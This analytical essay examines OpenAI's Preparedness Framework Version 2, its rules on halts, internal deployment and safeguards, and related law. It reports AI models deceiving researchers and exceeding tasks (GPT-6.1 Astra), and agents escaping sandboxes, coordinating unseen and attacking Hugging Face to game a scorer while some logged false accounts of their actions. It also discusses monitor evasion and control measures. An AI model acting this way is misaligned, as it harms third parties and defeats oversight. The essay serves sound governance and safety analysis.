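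Version 2 also omits the beta's requirement for dependable evidence of alignment. OpenAI wrote that its approach to Critical capabilities "will need to be robust" to misalignment and to malicious people inside or outside the company. This includes disloyal employees, whom the beta's requirement did not cover, but OpenAI had yet to work out the approach. Under Version 2, the company could also rely on oversight or restricted permissions without showing that the model is aligned. In Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI accepts that a model may be misaligned and looks for a practical reason why it could not do the harm in question.

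Meanwhile, staff want to use the model. The beta had no separate rule for internal use. Version 2 would require misalignment safeguards before OpenAI used the model widely inside the company, and would have done so since the model reached High. Version 2 is stricter here, and this may be its most important improvement for a model that never leaves the company.

To release the model later, OpenAI would need a score of Medium or below after mitigation under the beta, or safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk under Version 2. Mowshowitz called the move away from the beta's fixed limits a "rather large retreat", but conceded that the practical effect for High models was small, because both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model once it had added enough protection.

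Version 2 was therefore strictest before OpenAI had done any work on a Critical standard. Writing the standard makes the rule more flexible, and OpenAI decides both when to write it and how demanding to make it.

### If another developer goes first

Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in a capability area if another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable protections. The reason is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already plan attacks with another company's unprotected model, strict controls on OpenAI's equivalent will prevent less harm.

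Once OpenAI has confirmed the facts, it must meet three conditions. It must avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, make a public acknowledgement, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to show that they are more protective.

When OpenAI announced the new version, it said the clause applies when another company "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a company that might only "develop" one. A competitor's unreleased model could therefore count, although OpenAI would find it difficult to confirm the model's capabilities rigorously from outside.

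OpenAI did not say whether the clause can loosen the limit on development. The clause covers the "level of safeguards that we require" at High and Critical and is not restricted to released models, so it could plausibly lower the safeguards OpenAI needs while developing a Critical model. It applies less clearly to the halt, which is an instruction to stop that no level of safeguards can satisfy until OpenAI has specified a standard. The clause could still affect the halt indirectly if OpenAI cited another company's release as a reason to write a less demanding standard.

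The reasoning behind the clause is also weaker for development than for release. If attackers can use another company's unprotected model, OpenAI's restrictions on its own product achieve less. But the other company's model doesn't help stop a model on OpenAI's network from breaking out, or make faster AI research inside OpenAI easier to oversee. OpenAI should therefore find it hard to conclude that weaker safeguards against those dangers leave the overall risk unchanged. Theft is the main exception, since stealing a model is less useful when an equally capable one is freely available.

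Mowshowitz accepted much of the argument for the clause. He liked the requirement to acknowledge a change publicly, because OpenAI would in effect be accusing another company of acting irresponsibly. He wanted OpenAI to name that company and explain what it had done. He worried most that two developers might each claim to be the more careful one. To prevent this, he suggested that a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's model was no more capable than the other company's and that OpenAI took every precaution the other company did and more. He also warned that OpenAI could use the clause as an excuse when the other developer was well behind.

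Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any of these conditions applying. Whenever the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a deployment, OpenAI has it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including models from other companies that have crossed the thresholds. A competitor's carelessness can therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look more acceptable without OpenAI formally lowering any requirement or telling the public.

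### How much does Version 2 commit OpenAI to?

Much of Version 2 depends on the phrase "sufficiently minimize", and OpenAI did not state how small the remaining risk must be or how confident the SAG must be in its estimate. Suppose one monitoring system catches 90% of attempts to cause harm and another catches 99.9%. The difference could decide whether a Critical model is safe to train, but a reader of the framework could not tell whether either system would be enough. OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" in its announcement for what the phrase means in practice, but mostly provided a procedure.

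The procedure has some value because it requires OpenAI to identify, for each way that severe harm could happen, a safeguard, a method of measuring how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" it must meet. But OpenAI sets these thresholds internally, and nothing in the framework requires the threshold for a Critical model to be higher than for a High one. The examples OpenAI gives are all for the High level, and it cautions that many of the techniques need more research.

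OpenAI also requires only one type of argument for each route to harm. To address the danger from a misaligned model, for instance, it could rely on evidence that the model follows instructions, or that monitors would catch it if it didn't. One suggested test for good values is whether earlier models were free of significant unexpected failures in use. Passing this test would be weak support for training a Critical model, which by definition can do things that earlier models could not. A model that only rarely behaved badly might also pass the tests and cause harm later.

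A broader criticism is that even clear requirements would not bind the people who apply them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined Version 2 using affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object or text makes possible for different people. They sorted provisions by strength, according to whether the text demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action.

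Coggins and colleagues found that Version 2 contains many requests and no demands. The requests include evaluations in only 3 of the 24 risk areas in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature, and oversight of leadership's decisions by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The CEO can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or proceed without the group, which has no power to block this. They concluded that the framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation. They also doubted that the board would be an effective check, noting that its public attempt to hold the CEO to account in 2023 had failed.

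Coggins and colleagues' conclusion is correct in a strict sense, but their standard is very demanding. One of their arguments is that the framework is materially only a PDF file, which is equally true of the beta and of any other company's voluntary policy. This shows the limits of self-regulation, but not whether Version 2 is better or worse than the alternatives. They acknowledge that they did not analyse other frameworks or how Version 2 interacts with regulation.

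Their finding that Version 2 encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities is less convincing. The beta already allowed such releases, and their example, o1, came out before Version 2 existed. The paper does not analyse the halt clause, which would probably count as a request on its scale because leadership can end the halt by approving a standard.

Mowshowitz similarly thought that the framework does not commit OpenAI to anything, legally or practically, because leadership can make whatever decision it wants and can also rewrite the document. He credited the company for being open about this, which he preferred to promises it did not intend to keep. He knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at the Critical level and wanted OpenAI to say so if it agreed.

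OpenAI's reasons for the changes answer part of this criticism. The strongest is that re-running capability tests on a model with safeguards in place was a poor way to judge safety. Assessing each safeguard directly gives a more accurate view of the danger, particularly for a model that OpenAI keeps in-house. OpenAI also said that it was releasing models more often, sometimes without much new training, and needed methods that could keep up.

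There was also a reasonable case for leaving the Critical standard unwritten in 2025. OpenAI had no Critical model to study, so writing detailed safeguards would have involved a lot of guesswork, and a halt is a cautious default in that situation. But the company may end up writing the standard when it already has a valuable model on hold, which is when the pressure to set a low bar is greatest.

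A policy can also influence a company that is free to ignore it. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it tightened its security and paused any internal work on the model if that work did not yet meet the new requirements, citing the framework as its guide. Coggins and colleagues' conclusion would lead a reader to expect less, but OpenAI's response was voluntary, so it does not contradict them.

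The change log does not mention that OpenAI replaced its rule on when to stop developing a model. The beta required OpenAI to have enough protection ready before a model reached Critical, but in Version 2 OpenAI promised only to start working on that protection. The log's twelve entries cover the categories, the tests, the new reports and the role of the SAG. Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

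## Which unreleased models are tested, and what the public is told

A halt at the Critical level can take effect only if testing has shown that the model reached that level. Section 3.2 of Version 2 sets out which models OpenAI will test, and most qualify because the company plans to release them. An unreleased model can qualify if it is used as an agent inside the company. OpenAI may also select a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training, for testing.

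### What brings a model into scope

The general rule covers "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to deploy externally
- any agentic system, including "significant agents deployed only internally", that substantially advances the frontier of capability
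- a significant change in the conditions of use of an existing model, such as releasing its weights, that makes the earlier reports out of date
- an incremental update, or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one), with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

Only the second example mentions internal use, and it requires the agent to be significant and the advance substantial. OpenAI does not say what it would compare the agent with. If the comparison is with its own best internal system, an agent slightly better than last month's would not count, even if both were far ahead of anything on the market. Small advances could then add up to a large one over a year without any of them counting. If OpenAI notices that such an agent might plausibly reach a new threshold, the general rule should still cover it.

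A model that employees use only as a chat assistant fits none of the examples if OpenAI has no plan to release it. Whether the general rule covers it depends on what counts as a deployment, which Version 2 does not define.

The exception for existing Safeguards Reports saves OpenAI from repeating work, but it suits products better than internal tools. A report on a public chatbot may rely on refusals, identity checks and account bans, which offer little protection against an agent that already has an employee's permissions. Each report concerns a given deployment, so OpenAI should not reuse a report on a customer product to cover internal use, but Version 2 doesn't explicitly rule this out.

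The rule also requires OpenAI to guess a test's result before deciding whether to run it. A "plausible chance" is a low threshold, and the company can base its guess on the scale of training and earlier models. The guess is least reliable when a model is unexpectedly capable. The fourth example is meant to cover such cases, but OpenAI can't know that an update has improved a model unexpectedly until it measures the change.

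When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes "the final determination". This is stronger wording than Version 2 uses for safeguards, on which the group only makes recommendations. But OpenAI does not say who must bring unclear cases to the SAG, and leadership keeps its general power to decide without the group.

### Testing during training

OpenAI promises to select "an appropriate checkpoint during development" if its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before external release. But Version 2 does not specify who makes the forecast, how likely the danger must be, or whether one checkpoint is enough. The beta, by contrast, required tests throughout training, including one at every doubling of effective compute.

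Testing a single checkpoint gives limited protection. Suppose OpenAI tests a model halfway through training and finds it just below the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. If training continues for two more months without another test, the model could cross the threshold without OpenAI knowing that it had a duty to halt.

OpenAI points out that models now improve without much new training. This is a fair argument against scheduling tests by compute, because doublings of compute track capability less closely when capability comes from other sources. But it does not justify testing less during development, because a model can change more between two tests if a little extra training can add a lot of capability.

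OpenAI may well test more often than the framework requires. The introduction to Version 2 describes evaluations before deployment and "during development", but the framework sets no minimum frequency.

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. A test of the model alone would miss these risks. Apollo sells this kind of assessment, so it has an interest in wider access, but its point about timing holds regardless.

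### A model that is used for six months and dropped

Suppose OpenAI trains a strong programming model and plans to release it. Staff use it for six months, first as a chat assistant and then as an agent. The company then abandons the release. The table shows what Version 2 requires at each step.

| Step | Required testing | Who sees the result | Required publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A checkpoint, if forecasts suggest severe risk before release | The SAG | None |
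| Month 1: staff use it for chat | None clearly due yet | The SAG, if OpenAI runs tests | None |
| Month 2: it works as an agent on company code | Automated tests before this use, if it substantially advances the frontier | The SAG and leadership; employees can request a summary | None |
| Month 4: it gets new tools and more training | New tests, if the changes make the earlier reports out of date | The same people | None |
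| Month 6: OpenAI drops it | None | Nobody new | None |

The release plan brings the model into scope from the start, but it is unclear when OpenAI must test it. Version 2 requires the automated tests "prior to deployment". If "deployment" means only the planned release, OpenAI could wait until month six to run the tests, and might cancel the release before running them. If it also includes the first internal use, OpenAI must run them before month one. The second reading offers more protection, but the text does not require it.

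For the agent in month two, staff run the tests and send a Capabilities Report to the SAG. If the SAG finds that the model has reached High in cybersecurity, the High-level requirements for security and large-scale internal use apply. If it finds the model below High, staff can keep using it.

That finding may be out of date by month four, because better prompts and supporting software can improve the same model's performance. OpenAI promises to track new techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". An internal agent whose tools improve every week is a good candidate for reassessment, but Version 2 sets no schedule for reassessing it.

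If OpenAI drops the model, Version 2 imposes no further duty, such as deleting the weights or confirming that staff have stopped using them. A record should exist if the model was in scope, because OpenAI must document the reports sent to the SAG and the SAG's decision and reasoning.

### What OpenAI promises to publish

OpenAI promises to release information about its framework results for "major deployments", a term it does not define. The information includes the scope of testing, the evaluations in each Tracked Category, the reasoning behind the deployment decision and any other decisive context. For a model beyond the High threshold, OpenAI must also describe its safeguards. It can summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

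The list is built around a decision to deploy, so it fits a cancelled model badly. A very large internal rollout might count as a major deployment if the term is read broadly. But the passage does not require OpenAI to announce that an unreleased model has reached High or Critical, or that OpenAI has halted a model's development. The public could therefore learn less about a model OpenAI considered too dangerous to release than about one it considered safe.

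OpenAI makes no firm promise of outside testing for unreleased models either. It will work with third parties on deeper capability tests "when available and feasible" if it decides a deployment warrants them. The Safety Advisory Group may, but need not, ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

The reasons for secrecy mainly support leaving out details. Detailed results can show a competitor which methods worked, help a thief choose which weights to steal, or reveal how to get dangerous help from a model. A short notice that a model exists, has reached a given level and is in use inside the company would disclose much less.

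In August 2026, OpenAI showed that early notice is possible by giving a warning about GPT-6 Astra that Version 2 did not require. According to the launch announcement, staff had access to the model weeks before customers did. An account published only at launch would have come too late to inform outsiders about that earlier internal use.

OpenAI's testing also went beyond what Version 2 requires. The safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models. "Blocking" means staff cannot start using a model until it has gone through this process. Version 2 has no general requirement of this kind, because its thresholds concern what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave. The new process closes part of the gap at month one in the table, but OpenAI can change it without amending the framework.

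### The Frontier Governance Framework

The law also imposes some duties on OpenAI. The company's Frontier Governance Framework explains how it meets them, but covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. An employee using an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack would not clearly fit that description.

Other passages are broader. OpenAI defines systemic risk to include severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its most advanced models. It also says risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, which leaves the company free to decide when.

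The document sets out three tiers each for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation. The upper two cybersecurity tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of Version 2. The loss-of-control tiers cover more than Version 2, whose only thresholds in that area are for self-improvement. At Tier 2, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that a model is escaping human control.

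These tiers are the most relevant to an agent that never leaves the company. But OpenAI calls them exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement, and does not tie any of them to a halt or a specific set of safeguards.

OpenAI decides whether to approve a model based on its residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for "continued development and internal use", as well as for deployment. The company must record why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. If the risk is too high, the model "is not deployed" until further measures reduce it. OpenAI does not say in that sentence that training or internal use must also stop, but readers can infer it from the rule on approval, much as they have to with Version 2.

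OpenAI records its assessments in a model report and, again, publishes details in a system card or similar document "when a model launches". For models subject to the EU AI Act, it decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, or new connections to OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk, can also require an update. An internal agent goes through these kinds of change in its first months, but if OpenAI never launches the model, there may be no report to update.

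### What California requires

California's SB 53, the state's frontier AI transparency law, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the developer releases them. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted in September 2025, it requires them to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The statute's threshold for catastrophic risk is close to the one in the Frontier Governance Framework, but the statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths and covers only certain dangerous capabilities or behaviour.

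The statute gives circumvention of oversight as one example of a risk from internal use, but OpenAI treats it as the only one in its scope sentence. This may be loose drafting, since the company defines risk more broadly elsewhere. Read strictly, though, OpenAI's document covers less internal use than the statute calls for.

SB 53 also requires the company to explain in its framework how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. This is closer to a general checkpoint before internal use than anything in Version 2. But the law doesn't specify the tests or the acceptable level of risk, and the company doesn't need the state's permission to use the model.

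Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default interval is three months, but a company can set another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The summaries are confidential, and the statute exempts them from the state's public records law.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

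If OpenAI assessed the risk of the hypothetical model, it would submit about two summaries during the six months under the default schedule. State officials would therefore have some information about a model unknown to the public. OpenAI would not have to publish the transparency report that SB 53 requires for a newly deployed model, because the statute defines deployment as making a model available to third parties.

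Under the law, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty in court of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's framework for this purpose, so its commitments have legal force that those in Version 2 lack. That force depends on the wording, and phrases such as "in some cases" and "as appropriate" would give a court little to enforce.

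### What Europe requires before release

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires a full risk assessment before a company places a model with systemic risk on the market. The company must identify the risks, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm could be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similarly safe to an existing one or the company has looked for evaluators and found none.

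Companies send the results to the European Commission's AI Office in a model report, which is due by the time the model reaches the market. In limited cases, they can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later.

The code also applies during development. Companies must run lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development, among other measures. They should proceed with developing or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. The code is clearer than OpenAI's own document, under which the company "may from time to time" conduct lighter evaluations, with the release of an updated model as one possible trigger.

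These duties apply less clearly to a model that never reaches the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but its recitals, which guide interpretation, state that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A model used for six months to write OpenAI's software could be an object of research or an ordinary business tool, and the two are hard to separate in an AI company. Even if the code of practice applied in full, the detailed report would go to the AI Office and the public would see at most a summary.

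### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped the launch over safety concerns. The new model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, it had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

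OpenAI confirmed the decision later the same day, September 28. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to exceed its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The public learned why OpenAI stopped the release only in outline, and only after a newspaper had reported the story. These accounts do not give the rate of deception, the tests used or the score that would have been good enough. OpenAI's *Safety* news page for October 7 to November 9 lists an addendum on a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but no system card for GPT-6.1 Astra. Version 2 of the framework did not clearly require one, because Astra was not deployed.

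The stated reasons also do not correspond to a limit in the framework. Deception and overstepping instructions are not Tracked Categories, and a model can do both while remaining below every capability threshold. OpenAI seems to have applied a separate alignment standard. This is evidence that it will give up a release for safety reasons even when its published framework does not clearly require it. But outsiders have not seen that standard, so they cannot tell whether the next model meets it.

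It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's staff or internal agents kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the company wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users", which suggests concern about internal use but is not a ban. If the blocking evaluation described for GPT-6 Astra also applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, the newer model should have gone through it before staff began using the model. It could have passed and still failed a stricter evaluation for release. Whether internal use continued matters more here than it would for a model OpenAI dropped over cost, because a model that deceives its users and ignores the limits of a task is a poor candidate for work on sensitive internal systems.

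SB 53 would not necessarily have produced a public answer. Deception found in tests designed to elicit it is not a reportable incident. If OpenAI assessed catastrophic risk from using the model internally, it would have sent the summary to the state confidentially.

### What the embedded assessors can see

On September 12, 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. In November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessments cover model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

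Apollo has the broader remit of the two organisations with the clearest plans. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study models during training, evaluation and internal deployment, looking for attempts by the models to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. Apollo wants to know whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

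This could provide evidence unavailable from a test just before release. If a model behaves well in evaluations but tampers with a monitoring tool during ordinary work, Apollo has some chance of finding out. Apollo's access is limited, but OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may explain the limits in public. This matters because readers can learn little from a report of no problems if they don't know which models and records the assessors could examine.

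Transluce has a narrower task. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week, on-site review of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training. Transluce aims to judge how well these tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). The tests are close to the ones that mattered for GPT-6.1 Astra. The review could show whether OpenAI's decisions are based on good evidence, though it would not necessarily cover what a model does once staff start using it.

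Neither plan includes checking whether an unreleased model has reached High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category. Apollo and Transluce are studying how models behave and how to test that behaviour, but the duty to halt development depends on capability. The SAG's findings on capability could therefore still go unchecked by outsiders.

The programme has also disappointed people who took Altman's pledge literally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He accepts that the pilot may satisfy a separate commitment under what he calls the White House Accord, but argues that it falls short of the September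 promise, which OpenAI did not mention in its announcement. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Apollo's and Transluce's placements are both temporary, and Version 2 does not require OpenAI to replace them when they end.

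## Safeguards for large-scale use inside OpenAI

Version 2 has only one rule on how OpenAI may use a model internally before it reaches the Critical level. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards that meet its High standard "for large-scale internal deployment". The rule is meant for a model that might use its hacking skills against OpenAI's own controls.

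OpenAI defined neither "large-scale" nor "internal deployment". Scale could refer to the number of employees who use a model, the number of agents running at once, or how much of the company's work depends on the model. If five researchers each ran 10,000 agents at once, the deployment would be small by the first measure but large by the second.

There are good reasons to tie the rule to scale. A model that does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks will do so about once every 100 days if a few researchers give it 1,000 tasks a day, but about ten times a day if the whole company gives it a million. Staff also need to try a model on a small scale before they can design safeguards for it. But scale is a poor guide to the harm one agent can do, since a single agent with administrator rights might be able to switch off the monitoring of all the others.

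Internal use also tends to grow gradually, and Version 2 sets no point at which OpenAI must decide whether it has become large. Until OpenAI decides that it has, only the security controls apply.

The High standard is also vague, because it uses the same undefined phrase, "sufficiently minimize". It covers only severe harm as Version 2 defines it, so OpenAI could comply by presenting evidence about only the largest disasters, though the same safeguards would probably help against smaller incidents.

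### The five claims

To meet the standard, OpenAI must identify every plausible known way the model could cause severe harm and address each with at least one of five claims. The examples of evidence below come from an appendix that OpenAI calls illustrative.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself | Tests of long-range autonomy |
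| Value alignment | The model avoids causing harm in new situations, even without instructions, and shows minimal signs of deception or scheming | Testers' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour; the record of earlier models in use |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows even vague instructions, and these rule out the routes to harm | Large-scale use, or tests in realistic settings |
| Reliable and robust system oversight | People and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions and attempts to undermine safeguards | Trials in which testers play a hostile agent and measure how often monitors catch it |
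| System architecture | The model lacks the access or tools it would need | Attempts to break the controls, including tests of the model against deliberately weaker versions |

The easiest claim to make about a weak model is that it lacks autonomous capability, but this stops being true as models improve. The two alignment claims could still hold for more capable models, but they require OpenAI to predict how a model will behave in untested situations.

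Oversight and system architecture don't depend on the model being aligned, so they are more reassuring when its alignment is uncertain. However, the rule applies to models that are good at finding flaws in software. Monitors and sandboxes are software, so these models are also more likely to defeat them.

Version 2 does not require a safeguards case to combine several claims, but a case that rested on only one would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that organisations should protect each security objective with multiple independent controls and never assume that any one is fully robust.

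### Two readings of the same table

OpenAI set out the rule in a table with columns for the capability threshold, the associated risk and the required safeguards. In the risk column, OpenAI warns about models that get past sandboxes and monitoring. The warning begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The safeguards column does not repeat this condition.

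On a plain reading, the framework requires OpenAI to have misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model that reaches High in cybersecurity. The threshold column describes only hacking ability, and the requirements in a row would normally apply once a model meets that row's threshold.

The five claims also support this reading. One of them is that the model lacks autonomous capability, and OpenAI could comply for a model with little autonomy by showing this. If the rule covered only autonomous models, that claim would be useless for the one category in which Version 2 requires misalignment safeguards at High.

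OpenAI reads the rule as applying only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The safeguards are meant to reduce the risk described in the neighbouring column, which may not arise without autonomy. Elsewhere in Version 2, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy in a model rated High or Critical. This suggests that OpenAI saw the combination of the two abilities as the main danger.

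The plain reading fits the wording better, though OpenAI's reading fits the reason for the rule. In practice, they differ mainly in the burden of proof. Under the plain reading, OpenAI must produce evidence that a model lacks autonomy or show that other safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's reading, it can use the model widely without a safeguards case until it concludes that the model is autonomous. Version 2 sets no threshold for that conclusion.

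### GPT-5.3-Codex

The difference became important in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber benchmarks. On one of them, a set of multi-step operations in simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with about 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

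OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High for hacking, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the level and added safeguards as a precaution. It did not require safeguards for autonomy, writing that it did not yet have evidence of the long-range autonomy that a serious internal incident would require. However, it also wrote that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes.

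The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage operations. Irregular's test seems closer to Version 2's definition, since a model can stay productive for a long time without being able to complete an attack alone. OpenAI may well have been right about the model, but it lacked a good way to check.

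When Apollo Research instructed the model to sabotage AI research tasks, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. The tasks were short and ran in a sandbox, and they did not test whether the model could hide sabotage from realistic monitoring. Apollo also found that the model rarely acted deceptively.

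OpenAI had begun monitoring internally deployed models five months earlier, and the system covered all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, through standard software set-ups. But the monitors reviewed actions only after the model had taken them. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require.

In a note in the system card, OpenAI called the wording of Version 2 "ambiguous" and said it had always meant to require both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It promised to make this more explicit in a future version, which has not yet appeared.

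The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules by launching the model without the required misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

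OpenAI replied that the model had gone through the company's full testing and governance process. It said that substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

The dispute was mostly about whether the rule applied. Neither side seems to have argued about whether OpenAI's internal use was large-scale, and OpenAI did not claim that its monitoring met the standard. The Midas Project had a strong case on the wording. Its complaint about timing was also fair, because OpenAI announced its interpretation in the safety report for the model that would otherwise have triggered the requirement. A company that finds a real ambiguity in its own safety rule can follow the stricter reading until it amends the text.

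The complaint also had legal implications because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling or penalty has followed.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face breach. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the legal grounds as the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. A court could decide the case without interpreting the rule on internal deployment. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking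 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 breach began while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities.

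The agents got around their isolation, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. It disclosed the breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI received a security alert on July 19, linked the breach to its models the next day and disclosed its role on July 21.

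An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other skills. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers, contributed less.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

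Many of these agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions, but also describes agents trying to satisfy a check that they wrongly believed the scorer would make. Many already had the correct answer, and the attack did not improve their scores.

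These findings expose weaknesses in several of the five claims:

- **Lack of autonomous capability.** The agents worked for days without human direction. They also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, so a test of one agent at a time might have missed the danger.
- **Value and instruction alignment.** Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Others refused to take part, which suggests that testing a small sample of agents could give a misleading impression of how a large group will behave.
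- **Oversight.** About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some false information about what the agent had done, although METR saw this only on a small scale. Monitors that rely on such records could miss harmful actions.
- **System architecture.** OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found flaws in it that nobody knew about.

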